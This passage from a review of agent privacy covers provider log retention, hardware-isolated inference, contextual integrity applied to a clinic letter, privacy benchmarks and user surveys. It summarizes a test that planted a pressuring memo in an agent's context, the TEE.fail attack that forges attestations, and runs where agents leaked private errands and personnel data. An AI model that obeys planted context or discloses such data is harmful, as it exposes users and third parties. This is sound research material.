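Large cloud companies also act as intermediaries when they resell models. Google keeps logs of all prompts and responses for up to 30 days when customers use the Claude Fable and Mythos models, or several series of OpenAI's models, on its cloud platform. Anthropic says this data stays within the cloud provider's environment. According to Google, customers who want to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must agree to share the data with Anthropic for misuse checks. Google also says that model providers run automated tools on the logs, so knowing where a log is stored is little help in working out who can analyze it.

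### Hardware-isolated inference

So far the user has had to trust the provider about everything that happens on its servers. Hardware-isolated inference lets her own device check some of it. The model runs in a protected area of a server, where the processor encrypts the working memory and blocks access by the rest of the machine, including its administrators.

1. When the server starts, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it loads. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
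2. The server creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one inside the protected area. The chip signs the fingerprint together with the public key, using a signing key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. The user's device checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in a public list of approved software versions.
4. If both checks succeed, the device encrypts the request with the server's public key. Every other machine on the way handles only scrambled text.
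5. The server decrypts the request inside the protected area, runs the model, encrypts the answer for the device and deletes the request.

In symbols, with $H$ for the fingerprint function, $p$ for the server's public key and $k$ for the chip's signing key, the attestation is

$$a = \mathrm{Sign}_k\big(H(\text{software}),\, p\big)$$

and the device sends the request, encrypted under $p$, only if $a$ is valid and $H(\text{software})$ is on the public list. The deletion in step 5 depends on the same check. If outsiders can inspect the approved software and find that it writes nothing to disk, a server that keeps logs would need different software, and its fingerprint would not match.

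Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for its phones and computers. It runs on servers with Apple's own chips, and Apple publishes the software for researchers to examine. Another company's relay hides the user's network address. Meta built Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. In November 2025, Google introduced Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models for features on its Pixel phones. These companies designed the systems for their own products. Smaller firms such as Tinfoil sell access to open-weight models that run in isolation, and these services are easier to connect to an agent like OpenClaw.

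The guarantee shows which software is running, but somebody still has to read that software and find its flaws. It also depends on the chip. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract secrets from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. On Intel machines, these secrets included keys for signing attestations, which an attacker could use to make an unprotected machine pass the check. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the company operating the data center has. The timing and size of requests also remain visible, and if the model searches the web, the search terms leave the protected area.

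A provider also cannot detect patterns of misuse across hundreds of requests if its servers retain none of them, which was Anthropic's reason for requiring 30 days of storage. Users may not find a service that offers both the strongest model and hardware isolation.

### Messages that were encrypted end to end

Many of the messages an agent reads arrived through WhatsApp, Signal or iMessage. These services use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message, not the company that runs the service. In the to-do list errand, the sister's message may have reached the laptop this way, but the agent then sent it to the model provider in a form the provider could read.

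*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) examines when an AI feature is compatible with end-to-end encryption. Under its strict definition, nobody except the sender and the recipients may learn anything about a message, even its first letter or whether it contains a certain word. Training a shared model on such messages is incompatible with this definition. Processing them to answer a user's request may be compatible, and should happen on the user's own device where possible. If it happens elsewhere, the paper requires that no third party can see or use the content, or anything derived from it, without breaking the encryption, and that the content is used only for that user's requests.

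An ordinary request to a model provider fails the first condition. A request under ZDR also fails, because the provider's machines read the text even though they don't store it. Private Safety Processing keeps the text from OpenAI's staff but would probably fail too, because the label for the type of suspected misuse is derived from the content. Hardware isolation comes closer, but whether it meets the condition depends on whether defeating a chip's protection counts as breaking the encryption. An attack like TEE.fail defeats that protection without breaking the mathematics of the encryption.

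A personal agent that reads every incoming message resembles an assistant built into a messaging app more than it resembles a user occasionally forwarding a message, even though the user installed the agent herself. End-to-end encryption has never stopped a recipient from showing a message to someone else, and the user could have read her sister's message aloud to a friend. Knodel and colleagues are concerned with assistants that messaging companies build into their apps, which create new flows of data at scale between systems that used to be separate. They recommend that such assistants be off until users turn them on, and they list group consent among the difficulties, because one member of a chat may want the assistant while the others do not.

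The cryptographer Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University responded to the paper on his blog in January 2025, welcoming it without accepting all of its conclusions. He asked whom an agent works for once it can read everything on a person's phone. A government that cannot break the encryption might require the agent to search the messages and report what it finds. Neither local inference nor isolated hardware would prevent that, because the agent already has the readable text.

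In the terms of contextual integrity, each of these arrangements supplies a transmission principle.

| Arrangement | Transmission principle | What can override or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer account, training on | for this answer and for improving future models | deletion does not reach models already trained |
| Consumer account, training off | for this answer and for safety checks, until the user deletes it or a time limit expires | flags, feedback buttons, court orders |
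| Paid developer key | for this answer and for misuse checks, then deletion after 30 to 55 days | flags, court orders, features that store data for longer |
| Zero data retention | for this answer only, without storage | flags, legal duties, features outside the contract, models that require storage |
| Monitoring records under the customer's control | for this answer and for automated checks, with the customer controlling access to the text | suspected abuse images, legal duties |
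| Routing service | for forwarding, on the router's terms, and then on the provider's | a provider the user did not choose |
| Hardware-isolated inference | for this answer only, on a machine whose software the user's device has checked | physical attacks, software flaws, tools that send text elsewhere |

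## When sending personal context to the provider is appropriate

A provider's terms can permit information flows that people have good reason to object to, so the terms alone don't settle whether an agent should send a private letter. Nissenbaum's *Privacy in Context* sets out contextual integrity's nine-step procedure for judging practices that are too new to have their own norms. *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* (Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak, 2024) adds questions to help researchers work through each step.

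### A letter from the heart clinic

Suppose a hospital's heart clinic writes to ask the user to book a follow-up scan within six weeks. The letter contains a reference number and a link to the booking page. It also contains her diagnosis, a list of her medicines and a note that her father had a heart attack at 50. She tells her agent to book the scan for a morning when she is free. The agent reads the letter, sends it to the model provider, checks her calendar and fills in the clinic's form.

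The clinic wrote the letter, so the agent needs little justification for sharing information with the clinic, as long as it shares only what the booking requires. The flow to the provider is new, and the first six steps of the procedure are used to describe it and reach a provisional verdict.

| Step | Applied to the letter |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe the practice as a flow of information | an agent sends the full text to a remote model, which picks the next action |
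| 2. Find the social context | health care, because the purpose is to get a patient to a scan |
| 3. Name the subjects, sender and recipient | the user and her father; the user, through her agent; the provider |
| 4. Name the transmission principle | whatever the provider's terms and her settings allow, such as storage for 30 days |
| 5. Find the established norms and the departure from them | patients get help with their letters from people they know, not from a company that may store the text |
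| 6. Give a first verdict | no clear breach, but no norm that clearly covers the flow |

In step 2, Kumar and colleagues warn against confusing a context with a place, so neither the laptop nor the hospital is the social context here. In step 5, the norm that doctors must keep patients' letters confidential does not apply, because a patient may show her own letter to anyone. People have long asked relatives, friends and secretaries to help with appointments. These helpers usually know the patient and rarely keep a copy of the letter.

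Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* gives a shorter version of the procedure, with three possible outcomes at this point. If the flow conforms to the norms, the analysis ends. If it breaches a norm, or if no norm covers it (a "lacuna"), the analysis goes on to an evaluation. No norm seems to cover the letter, so it would go on to an evaluation.

Unsettled norms are a problem for contextual integrity. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theory judges an information flow against a norm but doesn't determine what the norm should be. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, may limit who can see a clinical record without specifying which nurse in a clinic may open a particular patient's chart. The paper concludes that an accountable person or body has to write the rule. A hospital has someone to do that, but a person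 using an agent at home has only herself, and the closest thing to a written rule is the provider's own terms.

Nissenbaum's partial answer, which she had reached by 2019, is that an evaluation doesn't need an older practice for comparison. It's enough to map the flow with the five parameters and then weigh the interests of the people affected, broader ethical and political values, and the purposes of the social context. Steps 7 and 8 cover these considerations.

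The user avoids a wait on the phone, and the clinic fills a slot. The provider earns a fee and, under some terms, gets text for training. The user bears the risk that a copy of the context remains after the task is done and reaches an intruder, a court or a reviewer. Her father also bears a little of that risk, though he does not benefit.

The broader values conflict. Letting her use the agent she chose respects her autonomy, but she may not know that it sends the whole letter. Kumar and colleagues also ask how a practice changes power relations. One company could end up with medical letters from millions of households, which no secretary ever had. Equality is a reason to allow the agent, since people who struggle with forms, eyesight or the language of the letter benefit most.

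A missed scan defeats the purpose of health care, so a flow that gets the patient to the clinic has much in its favor. Patients who expect companies to keep their letters might ask doctors not to put some things in writing, which would also defeat that purpose. Nissenbaum accepts that the purposes of health care can sometimes override a patient's wishes, as when doctors report a contagious disease to public health officials. It's hard to make a similar case for training a model on the letter. Better models may help patients in general, but that benefit is remote and hardly depends on this patient's diagnosis.

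The last step is a recommendation, which may come with conditions. For the letter, a reasonable recommendation would let the agent send the details the booking requires (the type of scan, the deadline and the reference number) to a provider that uses them to answer, deletes them soon afterwards and doesn't train on them. *POLAR-Bench* (2026), a privacy test for agents, has a similar example, in which a clinic needs to know the type of appointment, the patient's availability and the relevant medical background, but not her insurance numbers or full history.

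Nissenbaum's theory has no presumption in favor of data minimization, but the evaluation still supports it in this case. Sending the diagnosis and the father's heart attack would add risk without helping to book the scan.

### Whether the theory favors existing practice

When a new practice departs from established norms, the procedure starts with a presumption in favor of the norms. Van de Poel (2022) argues in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change* that this conservatism may cause problems when a technology raises new kinds of moral issues, and that the approach may miss some morally relevant effects.

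Nissenbaum concedes that her approach is conservative. She gives established norms the benefit of the doubt because they probably reflect a settled compromise between many interests, but she accepts a new practice if it does better in the evaluation. She also anticipates the objection that this is naive, since practices often become established because powerful people like them. She hopes an honest evaluation will expose such cases.

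In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis worries about the opposite effect over time. If a company's data practice survives a challenge in court, it can become part of the social background against which judges assess later practices. The same could happen with agents. Early products send whole letters and message histories because that was easy to build, and if enough people get used to it, the presumption will start to protect it. For now, the defaults of products like OpenClaw deserve no presumption, because they are too recent to count as a settled compromise between anyone's interests.

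### The provider as a tool or as a recipient

Step 3 listed the provider as a recipient, and many people would dispute that. If the hospital emails the letter, the user's email host stores it. If she reads it aloud to her sister over the phone, a phone company carries the call, but nobody would say she had told the phone company about her heart. On this view the provider is also a tool or a carrier, and has no more of a role in health care than the maker of her pen. The model turns her text into a booking on her instructions, no employee normally reads it, and the information stays within her own sphere.

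Much of the research on agents takes this view without arguing for it. *InferPriv* (2026), which tests whether assistants give away private facts by implication, considers the user, the assistant and an outside recipient, but not the company that runs the model. *POLAR-Bench* describes the user's model simply as trusted.

Others treat the provider as a recipient in its own right because it can keep, read and reuse the text. *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection* (2026) assumes that the remote provider can retain and inspect every request. Nissenbaum's term "flow" fits this view because she chose it as a neutral word for any passage of information from one party to another. Fitness trackers are a useful precedent because the device is a tool, but the company behind it holds the records and can send them elsewhere. In interviews that Kumar and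 colleagues analyzed, some people noted that Fitbit could pass on its users' data.

How well the carrier comparison holds depends on the provider's terms:

- **Hardware-isolated inference.** The comparison holds well, because the company can't ordinarily read the letter.
- **Zero data retention.** It mostly holds. Machines read the letter and then drop it, though the user relies on a promise with exceptions.
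- **A paid developer key.** It holds in part. Email hosts also scan messages, but mainly to protect the recipient from spam and viruses. The provider stores the letter for weeks in case the user herself is doing something harmful, which makes it a recipient with a narrow purpose of its own.
- **A consumer account with training on.** It fails, because the letter helps to build the company's next product.

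An email host would fail in the same way if it mined letters for advertising, because a company is a mere carrier only if it handles the text for the customer and nobody else. That is a condition on the flow, so calling the provider a tool is a claim about the transmission principle and doesn't remove the flow. One participant in the fitness interviews was comfortable with a doctor knowing her data but less so with the data "being in a file". Kumar and colleagues list the condition that data not be kept as ephemerality. By that standard, a stored copy of the letter matters even if nobody opens it.

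It therefore seems best to always count the provider as a recipient, but how much justification is needed to send the data should depend on the provider's terms for handling it. Under hardware isolation, booking a scan is enough to justify sending the letter. If the provider would use the letter for training, the user would need a reason to give the company her medical history, which booking a scan does not provide.

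Diamantis would object that the choice of comparison still decides the outcome, and that contextual integrity has no rule for choosing. Its supporters have compared a search engine to a public library and its users to researchers. He expects that Google would instead describe those users as consumers of its services or as a product for its advertisers. Advertisers and website owners would describe them in other ways, and all of these descriptions may be accurate. A model provider could likewise present itself as a carrier or as a service that improves by learning from its customers. The choice of description matters less if the question is whether the company may keep, read or reuse the text, because that can be checked through contracts and audits whatever the company calls itself.

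Diamantis's complaint about values is harder to answer. Nissenbaum lists many values, including freedom, security, efficiency and democracy, but doesn't rank them or say whether they matter more than the purposes of a particular context. At most stages of handling the letter, this makes no difference, because every consideration favors short storage and fewer details. It matters for misuse logs, because thirty days of storage helps a provider catch attackers, which benefits everyone, while the patient's interests favor immediate deletion. Reasonable people can disagree about that, and the procedure won't settle the disagreement. Diamantis also cites Prégent's (2025) *Why you should not use CI to evaluate socially disruptive technology*, which warns that such vagueness lets someone with bad intentions steer the evaluation. Writing out the steps at least lets others see which consideration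 decided the result.

### What agent privacy tests leave out

If the provider is a recipient, privacy tests for agents should measure what data it receives, but most measure only leakage to other people or services.

Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 agents on 117 everyday tasks in a simulated workspace with six apps, including a messenger, a calendar and a to-do list. Each task comes with items that the agent must share and items that it must not. If $V_{\text{leak}}$ is the set of forbidden items and $a^*$ is the message, calendar event or note that the agent finally produces, the agent leaks when

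$$V_{\text{leak}} \cap a^* \neq \emptyset$$

In one run, a user asked for a quick message to Nora about the remaining items on a to-do list. Claude Opus 4.7 sent Nora all 12, among them errands involving a plumber, a vet and a dry cleaner. On average, the agents leaked in 67.9% of tasks, and 12 of the 15 leaked in more than half. An agent's skill at the task did not predict how often it leaked. Gemini 3.1 Pro shared the required items in 96.6% of tasks and leaked in 98.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 shared them in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. Goel and Gurevych used a search that favored tasks likely to cause leaks, so the figures are better for comparing agents than for estimating how often leaks happen in ordinary use.

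In the main experiment, the model receives the contents of the apps as text, including every forbidden item. Whoever runs the model therefore receives those items too, in all 117 tasks and with even the most discreet of the 15 agents. Claude Opus 4.7 usually keeps private errands from someone like Nora, but by then the model has already received them. Goel and Gurevych tried three kinds of added instruction, which cut leakage in attempted tasks from 51.7% to between 15.8% and 19.0%, on average across three models, but did not reduce what the provider received. One told the agent to read only the fields it needed, but the model already had the rest in its input.

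In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested two DeepSeek and three Claude models using a local copy of OpenClaw. They gave each model an invented profile listing age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked it to prepare a tool call for a product offer. The test's privacy rules barred all four details from the call. The researchers planted a memo in the context to press the model to include them, for example by claiming that the launch could not go ahead otherwise.

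The models copied at least one detail into the call in 60 of 120 sessions, and in those sessions they copied an average of 3.25 of the four details. Leaks occurred in 66.7% of sessions when the prompt contained no privacy rule and in 26.7% under the strictest rule. Each combination of model, memo and rule was tested only once, so the comparisons between models are rough.

Dong and colleagues define a violation in three parts. In simplified notation, the definition is

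$$I(d) \wedge W(d, f) \wedge \neg A(d, s, f, p, r)$$

Here $I(d)$ means that a detail $d$ is in the model's input, and $W(d, f)$ means that the model writes it into field $f$ of a tool call. The last part, $\neg A$, means that the rules don't allow this for a detail from source $s$, given the purpose $p$ and the destination $r$. For the flow to the provider, the middle part drops out, since the detail arrives before the model writes anything. What remains is whether the detail is in the input and whether the rules allow the provider to have it for that purpose:

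$$I(d) \wedge \neg A(d, s, p, \text{provider})$$

The first condition was true in all 120 sessions, including the 60 that counted as clean. The researchers captured the proposed tool calls on their own machine without carrying them out, so the calls sent no profiles to outside services. But Claude models run only on remote servers, so the profiles had already left the machine before there was any tool call to score. Dong and colleagues insist that access to a fact is not permission to send it anywhere. The same distinction applies to the earlier step of sending context to the model provider, so being allowed to read the heart clinic's letter on the laptop doesn't give an agent permission to send it to that provider.

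Other tests have a similar design. *CI-Work* (2026), which covers office agents, counts a failure when the agent's final response gives the recipient sensitive entries. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) reviews earlier tests and notes that PrivacyLens, one of the best known, loads the full context in advance and scores a single final action. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of the field, lists what a complete evaluation would measure, including search queries, reasoning traces and memory across sessions. It finds that few evaluations cover more than two or three of these, and its list has no separate entry for the text that reaches the model provider.

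*Protecting Private Values* is an exception. It counts a trial as free of detectable exposure only if no protected value $v$ turns up in any message $q$ bound for the provider:

$$\forall q \in Q,\ \forall v \in P:\ \text{Match}(v, q) = 0$$

Measuring only one of the two flows can mislead a user choosing between models. In *POLAR-Bench*, leading models withheld more than 99% of protected details from the outside party. Small open-weight models, the kind people most often run on their own devices, did much worse, and the weakest disclosed more than half. A user who relied on these scores would pick a remote model for privacy. That model would disclose less to the clinic, but its provider would receive everything the local model would have kept on her laptop.

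Some of these tests also use contextual integrity loosely. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, checked nine earlier works on language models against four basic claims of the theory. Seven described flows with all five parameters, but only one treated privacy as appropriate flow rather than as secrecy, minimization or legal compliance. None used the theory's concept of privacy norms or mentioned Nissenbaum's procedure for judging whether a norm is legitimate.

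The nine works used laws or people's stated preferences as substitutes for norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate privacy. Preferences can also mislead, since patients may dislike a duty to report certain diseases even though it serves public health. None of the nine checked whether a model's verdict changes when someone rewords the question or reorders the answers, although other research has found that it often does. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu want researchers to stop claiming that the earlier work measures privacy in the theory's sense, but they don't consider it obsolete.

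Some of the same criticism applies to the newer tests. Goel and Gurevych acknowledge that their lists of forbidden items reflect judgments that may differ between cultures and organizations. Dong and colleagues include data minimization in their definition of contextual privacy, one of the combinations that Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reject. A "leak" in such a test shows that the agent broke the test's rule, but the rule itself still needs justification. *CI Washing Bingo*, an online list of common misuses of the theory, includes omitting one of the five parameters, and tests that ignore the provider omit an entire flow.

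Two of the nine works did look at what reaches a remote model. One rewrote users' prompts before a chatbot received them, and the other had a local model query a remote one without passing on private details. The second measured success by counting leaked names, places and similar items. This count is easy to automate but is little help in judging whether the provider should have had the other information it received.

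### Messages and files from other people

The heart clinic's letter also contains information about the user's father, who never asked an agent for anything. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of how models handle information that concerns several people at once, adds "secondary subjects" to the five parameters to cover people like him. One of its real examples is a journalist who pasted WhatsApp messages containing other people's information into a chatbot to get help with an article. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research, describes many ways that other people's information reaches an assistant. Mailboxes, shared documents and meeting recorders capture information about people who don't use the assistant, and wearable devices pick up the voices of relatives and strangers.

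The usual justification for sending private text to a company is the user's consent, but a user can consent only for herself. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025), which examines a draft EU law, gives an example in which Alice and Bob both allow their email provider to analyze their messages for targeted marketing, and Alice then writes to Bob about Carol in detail. The provider learns a lot about Carol, who has not consented. European data protection authorities disapproved of such cases, and the European Data Protection Supervisor recommended a rule that processing based on a user's consent must not harm the rights of other people whose data is in the message.

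The online post *I TRUST YOU BUT YOUR AI AGENT IS A SNITCH* applies the argument to agents. It describes a Signal chat with a friend whose agent forwards the conversation to Anthropic, and calls for agents to stay out of private chats unless everyone in them consents. It also suggests a signal that a chat could send to keep agents out, and a pledge by developers that their agents will announce themselves. The post overstates the danger when it calls the provider's copy permanent, because many terms require deletion within weeks. It also overstates it when it claims that the company owes the friend no privacy protection, because European law protects people who aren't users. Neither point affects the central complaint that the friend's correspondents have agreed to nothing and may not know about the agent.

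The reply is that people have long let others handle their correspondence. Secretaries open their employers' mail. Email companies store letters from people who never signed up with them. Someone with poor eyesight may use software to read messages aloud, and a worried friend may show her husband a text and ask how to answer. Hardly anyone asks the sender first. Requiring consent from everyone mentioned would forbid much of this and let any member of a large group chat veto the tools the others use. Nissenbaum's theory partly supports the reply, since it treats consent as only one transmission principle among many, and she rejects the idea that the data subject's control should decide every case.

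The comparison with secretaries and mail services applies to an agent only if it meets similar standards. A secretary owes confidentiality, and correspondents often know that she exists. A mail service may carry letters but not use them for itself, as the example of Carol shows. An agent may also read years of messages for one errand, while the worried friend shows her husband a single text. So the comparison justifies sending messages to a provider that uses them only to answer the user and then deletes them. It doesn't justify training on them, because the user would be giving the company something her friends never gave her to pass on. European law's exemption for household activities may cover the user, but it doesn't settle what she owes her friends.

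**Messages from friends.** What a friend would expect depends on the message. A friend who writes to move dinner to eight o'clock wants the user to act on it, so letting an agent update her calendar helps him too. In the to-do list errand, the sister who wrote about her biopsy was confiding in one person. An agent could justify sending a reminder to call her on Thursday, but could hardly justify sending her medical details for a list of chores. Many people confide in a friend without stating conditions, and Kumar and colleagues count unspoken conditions as transmission principles too.

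**Group chats.** A group chat contains personal information about many people, who may expect different things. If the members agreed to have their messages disappear after a week and the user's agent sends them to a provider that stores requests for 30 days, the provider's copy outlasts that explicit limit. The choice of an encrypted app is weaker evidence of what members expect, because people also choose these apps for convenience or because their friends use them. It still suggests that the members didn't expect a company to read their messages. A user who wants help with a busy group can tell the others that she uses an agent, which takes little effort and lets them object or discuss a subject elsewhere.

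Suppose a manager asks her agent to find a free hour for a meeting, and the agent opens a folder that contains a colleague's performance review. The manager's job allows her to read the review, but that permission doesn't extend to her personal agent or the company behind its model. The agent could also leak the review to other people. In one run by Goel and Gurevych, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put confidential personnel information about three employees into a status update for a coworker.

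A workplace, unlike a group of friends, has someone with the authority to set a rule, and experiments by Thornton and colleagues suggest that the model should not set it. They asked language models to label invented clinical documents with the roles that may receive them. The models judged a document's sensitivity correctly in 78% to 86% of cases, but one configuration reproduced the full list of permitted roles for only 23% of documents. In real US court cases about health privacy, the most accurate configuration still allowed 11 of 20 prohibited disclosures. The manager's employer may have approved an agent under a business contract that covers personnel files. Her own subscription has different terms, and her employer never agreed to them on the colleague's behalf.

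## What users expect and accept

An employer can write a rule for personnel files, but nobody writes one for a person using an agent at home. If most people agreed on which private text an agent may send to a model provider, that agreement could serve as one. Researchers have looked for such agreement through surveys, choice experiments and interviews. They have mostly asked what may happen to chatbot conversations once a company has them, or what an agent may tell other people, so their findings apply only indirectly to what an agent may send to a provider.

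### Passing on stored conversations

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Each participant read 30 short invented scenarios in which someone received the participant's ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied the recipient, the recipient's country, the purpose, the topic of the conversations, whether the participant had agreed to the collection or knew of it, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether they still contained identifying information. For each scenario, participants rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate the sharing was and how much it would concern them.

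The analysis treats a rating as a sum of separate effects. In simplified notation,

$$y_{ij} = \mu + \sum_{f=1}^{7} \beta_f(x_{ijf}) + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is participant $i$'s rating of vignette $j$, and $\mu$ is the average rating of a reference vignette. The term $\beta_f(x_{ijf})$ is the effect of changing detail $f$ from its reference version, $u_i$ is how lenient the participant is in general, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains. These are some of the estimates, in points out of 100, with standard errors in brackets:

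| Change to the vignette | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Participant did not know of the collection, instead of agreeing in advance | −4.15 (0.76) | +2.42 (0.73) |
| Participant knew of it, instead of agreeing in advance | −0.37 (0.71) | +0.23 (0.71) |
| Conversations not anonymous | −1.36 (0.58) | +1.12 (0.58) |
| Identifying information left in | −2.03 (0.59) | +2.33 (0.58) |
| A big tech company instead of a hospital | +1.28 (1.07) | +0.18 (1.12) |
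| Training AI models instead of improving users' experience | −0.38 (1.16) | +0.54 (1.13) |
| Health conversations only, instead of all conversations | −0.44 (0.86) | +1.26 (0.89) |

An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance. By that standard, secrecy and identifying information affected ratings of both appropriateness and concern. Anonymity affected appropriateness, but its effect on concern fell just short of the threshold. The recipient, the purpose and the topic had no detectable effect. The published appropriateness figures for the recipient's country duplicate those for two of the recipients, apparently by mistake, so only the concern ratings support the finding that country made no difference.

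Even the clear effects are small. Dropping all three safeguards (advance consent, anonymity and the absence of identifying information) lowered appropriateness ratings by about 7.5 points, while individual ratings had a standard deviation of 31. Participants disliked the sharing even with every safeguard in place, as the reference vignette, which included all three, scored only about 41.

Tran and colleagues found that participants who merely knew about the collection rated it almost the same as those who had agreed to it. Participants therefore seem to have objected mainly to secrecy, although the researchers describe their first result as the effect of informed consent. If users feel the same way about agents, telling them plainly that a file is about to go to a model provider would address part of their objection, even without asking permission.

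The recipient's lack of effect is hard to reconcile with contextual integrity, which counts the recipient among its five parameters. It doesn't refute the theory, because the analysis adds up the separate effects of the seven details, while the theory predicts that they work in combination. It is fairly ordinary for a hospital to use a patient's health conversations to assess her mental health, but not to use her work conversations to personalize advertising. Averaged over all such pairings, a hospital may score no better than an insurance company. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't isolate these more complex flows without a greater risk of false positives. The details that mattered also came last in every vignette, where a participant tired by her twenty-fifth scenario might be most likely to look.

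Participants in the same survey rated their willingness to give chatbots access to other data in return for more personalized answers. On a scale where 50 is neutral, willingness averaged 62.9 for their chatbot history, 34.9 for their search history, 21.4 for their device and 16.6 for their email. When they were instead offered a premium subscription worth $200 a month, willingness rose only to 26.7 for the device and 24.7 for email.

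Participants seem firmly opposed to giving an assistant broad access, which tools such as OpenClaw need, in exchange for a vague benefit. A person who refuses that offer might still let an agent read one letter to book a scan. Nearly three quarters of the participants used free accounts, so a $200 plan may have been worth little to them. The researchers added these questions after registering their study plan, and their sample had higher shares of men, Democrats and graduates than the US population.

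### The price of a human reader

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) estimates the monetary value users place on some of the terms that providers set. Zou, who works for a company called Profound, surveyed 1,999 US adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. Each made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether people reviewed conversations, whether the provider trained its model on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

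From these choices, Zou estimated how much each feature and each extra dollar reduced a plan's appeal. Dividing one by the other turns a feature into money:

$$\text{value of avoiding a feature} = \frac{\beta_{\text{feature}}}{\beta_{\text{price}}}$$

Participants were 11.6 percentage points more likely to choose a plan without human review than one with it. Each extra dollar in monthly price lowered a plan's chance of being chosen by about one percentage point, so avoiding human review was worth about $11 a month to them.

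| Feature to avoid | Average value per month | For non-sensitive tasks | For highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 | about the same | about the same |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

Participants stated these preferences without paying anything, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. Zou gives no margins of error for the dollar values and calculates them only from choices in which the participant picked one of the plans. The ranking is probably more reliable than the amounts, since the value for human review was nearly four times the value for training.

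Zou suggests that participants imagined an employer, a contractor or a government official reading their words. The plans specified only whether humans reviewed conversations, so the price may reflect very different fears. A user might pay a lot to keep her employer from reading her conversations, but much less to avoid a reviewer who is bound to secrecy and reads only occasional flagged conversations.

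Zou's ranking, in which human review worries users more than training does, matters when a user chooses between accounts. A paid developer key usually rules out training, but the provider's staff may still read text that a filter flags. The key therefore removes the smaller worry and leaves some of the larger one. However, human review was either present or absent in the experiment, while on such an account it affects few requests.

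Zou's result is compatible with the survey of ChatGPT users because the two studies varied different things. Zou left the company unnamed and varied whether people read the text, and participants would pay $11.20 a month to keep human readers away. The survey's vignettes varied the recipient, and replacing a hospital with a tech company or an insurer hardly changed the ratings. Every recipient was an organization or a researcher, and none of the vignettes promised that only machines would process the conversations. A person may dislike strangers reading her chats without caring much which strangers they are, which would explain both results.

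The recipients in the vignettes were also third parties, who received conversations that ChatGPT already held. Participants may have objected to the sharing itself, whoever the recipient was. An agent's first transmission to a provider is a different flow, so a null result for third parties can't show that users don't care which provider receives it.

The studies also differ on whether content matters. Zou's participants valued avoiding human review about 60% more for highly sensitive tasks than for non-sensitive ones, whereas the topic of the conversations made no clear difference to the vignette ratings in Tran and colleagues' study. Zou's participants judged for themselves how sensitive a task was, while Tran and colleagues used fixed topics such as "health and wellness", which covers both a jogging plan and a biopsy. If that explains the different results, an agent that sorts text by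 topic will be poor at identifying what its user considers private.

### Names, details and messages sent by an agent

*It's My Agent, Not Me* and *CIDER* (both Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examine what people let an agent tell others. Both report 169 participants, 60 scenarios and 14,850 ratings from August 2025, so they almost certainly describe the same data collection. Agreement between them is therefore not additional evidence.

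In each scenario, someone shares private information in a way that breaks a common norm. In one, a person tells a mutual friend about the new routine of a woman who survived violence from her partner. The researchers prepared nine versions of each message, one for each combination of three levels of detail and three levels of identifiability. The least revealing version of this message is "A friend of mine is settling into a healthier daily routine." The most revealing version gives the woman's name as Emily and includes the park where she jogs and the place where she attended a meeting.

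Participants judged about ten scenarios each, always as the sender, the recipient or the person the message was about. For some, a human sent the messages, and for others the sender's AI agent sent them automatically. Participants answered yes or no when asked whether they would feel comfortable with each version.

Acceptance fell from 73.76% for the mildest versions to 29.21% for the fullest. When the message was about someone other than the sender, identifiers mattered much more than detail. The model's coefficients imply that the odds of acceptance (acceptances divided by refusals) were nearly ten times as high for a message that identified nobody as for one that fully identified the person. Making a very detailed message general only about doubled the odds. When senders shared their own information, either change less than doubled the odds.

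This somewhat supports removing the sister's name before her message leaves the laptop. The support is limited because the study's recipients were people, and a provider that handles the user's other messages may be able to work out who "a relative" is.

Using an agent didn't clearly lower acceptance overall, but it made identifiers matter more. When senders shared their own information in person, they hardly minded including their names, but they were much less willing to include them when an agent sent the message. In an exploratory analysis, recipients accepted fully identifiable messages about the sender 28 to 30 percentage points less often when an agent sent them, and fully identifiable messages about someone else 13 to 15 points less often. They accepted detailed messages about someone else 14 to 16 points more often with an agent if the messages didn't identify the person. So the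 rules people follow when they write their own messages may not carry over to an agent.

Guo and colleagues expected a participant's role to affect overall acceptance, with the people a message was about likely to be the most cautious. They found no clear overall difference between roles. Recipients were more tolerant of identifiers in messages about other people, but the people the messages were about reacted to identifiers much as senders did. This is mildly reassuring for a user who has to guess what her sister would accept. However, the participants only imagined themselves in these roles, and someone with a real biopsy result might feel differently.

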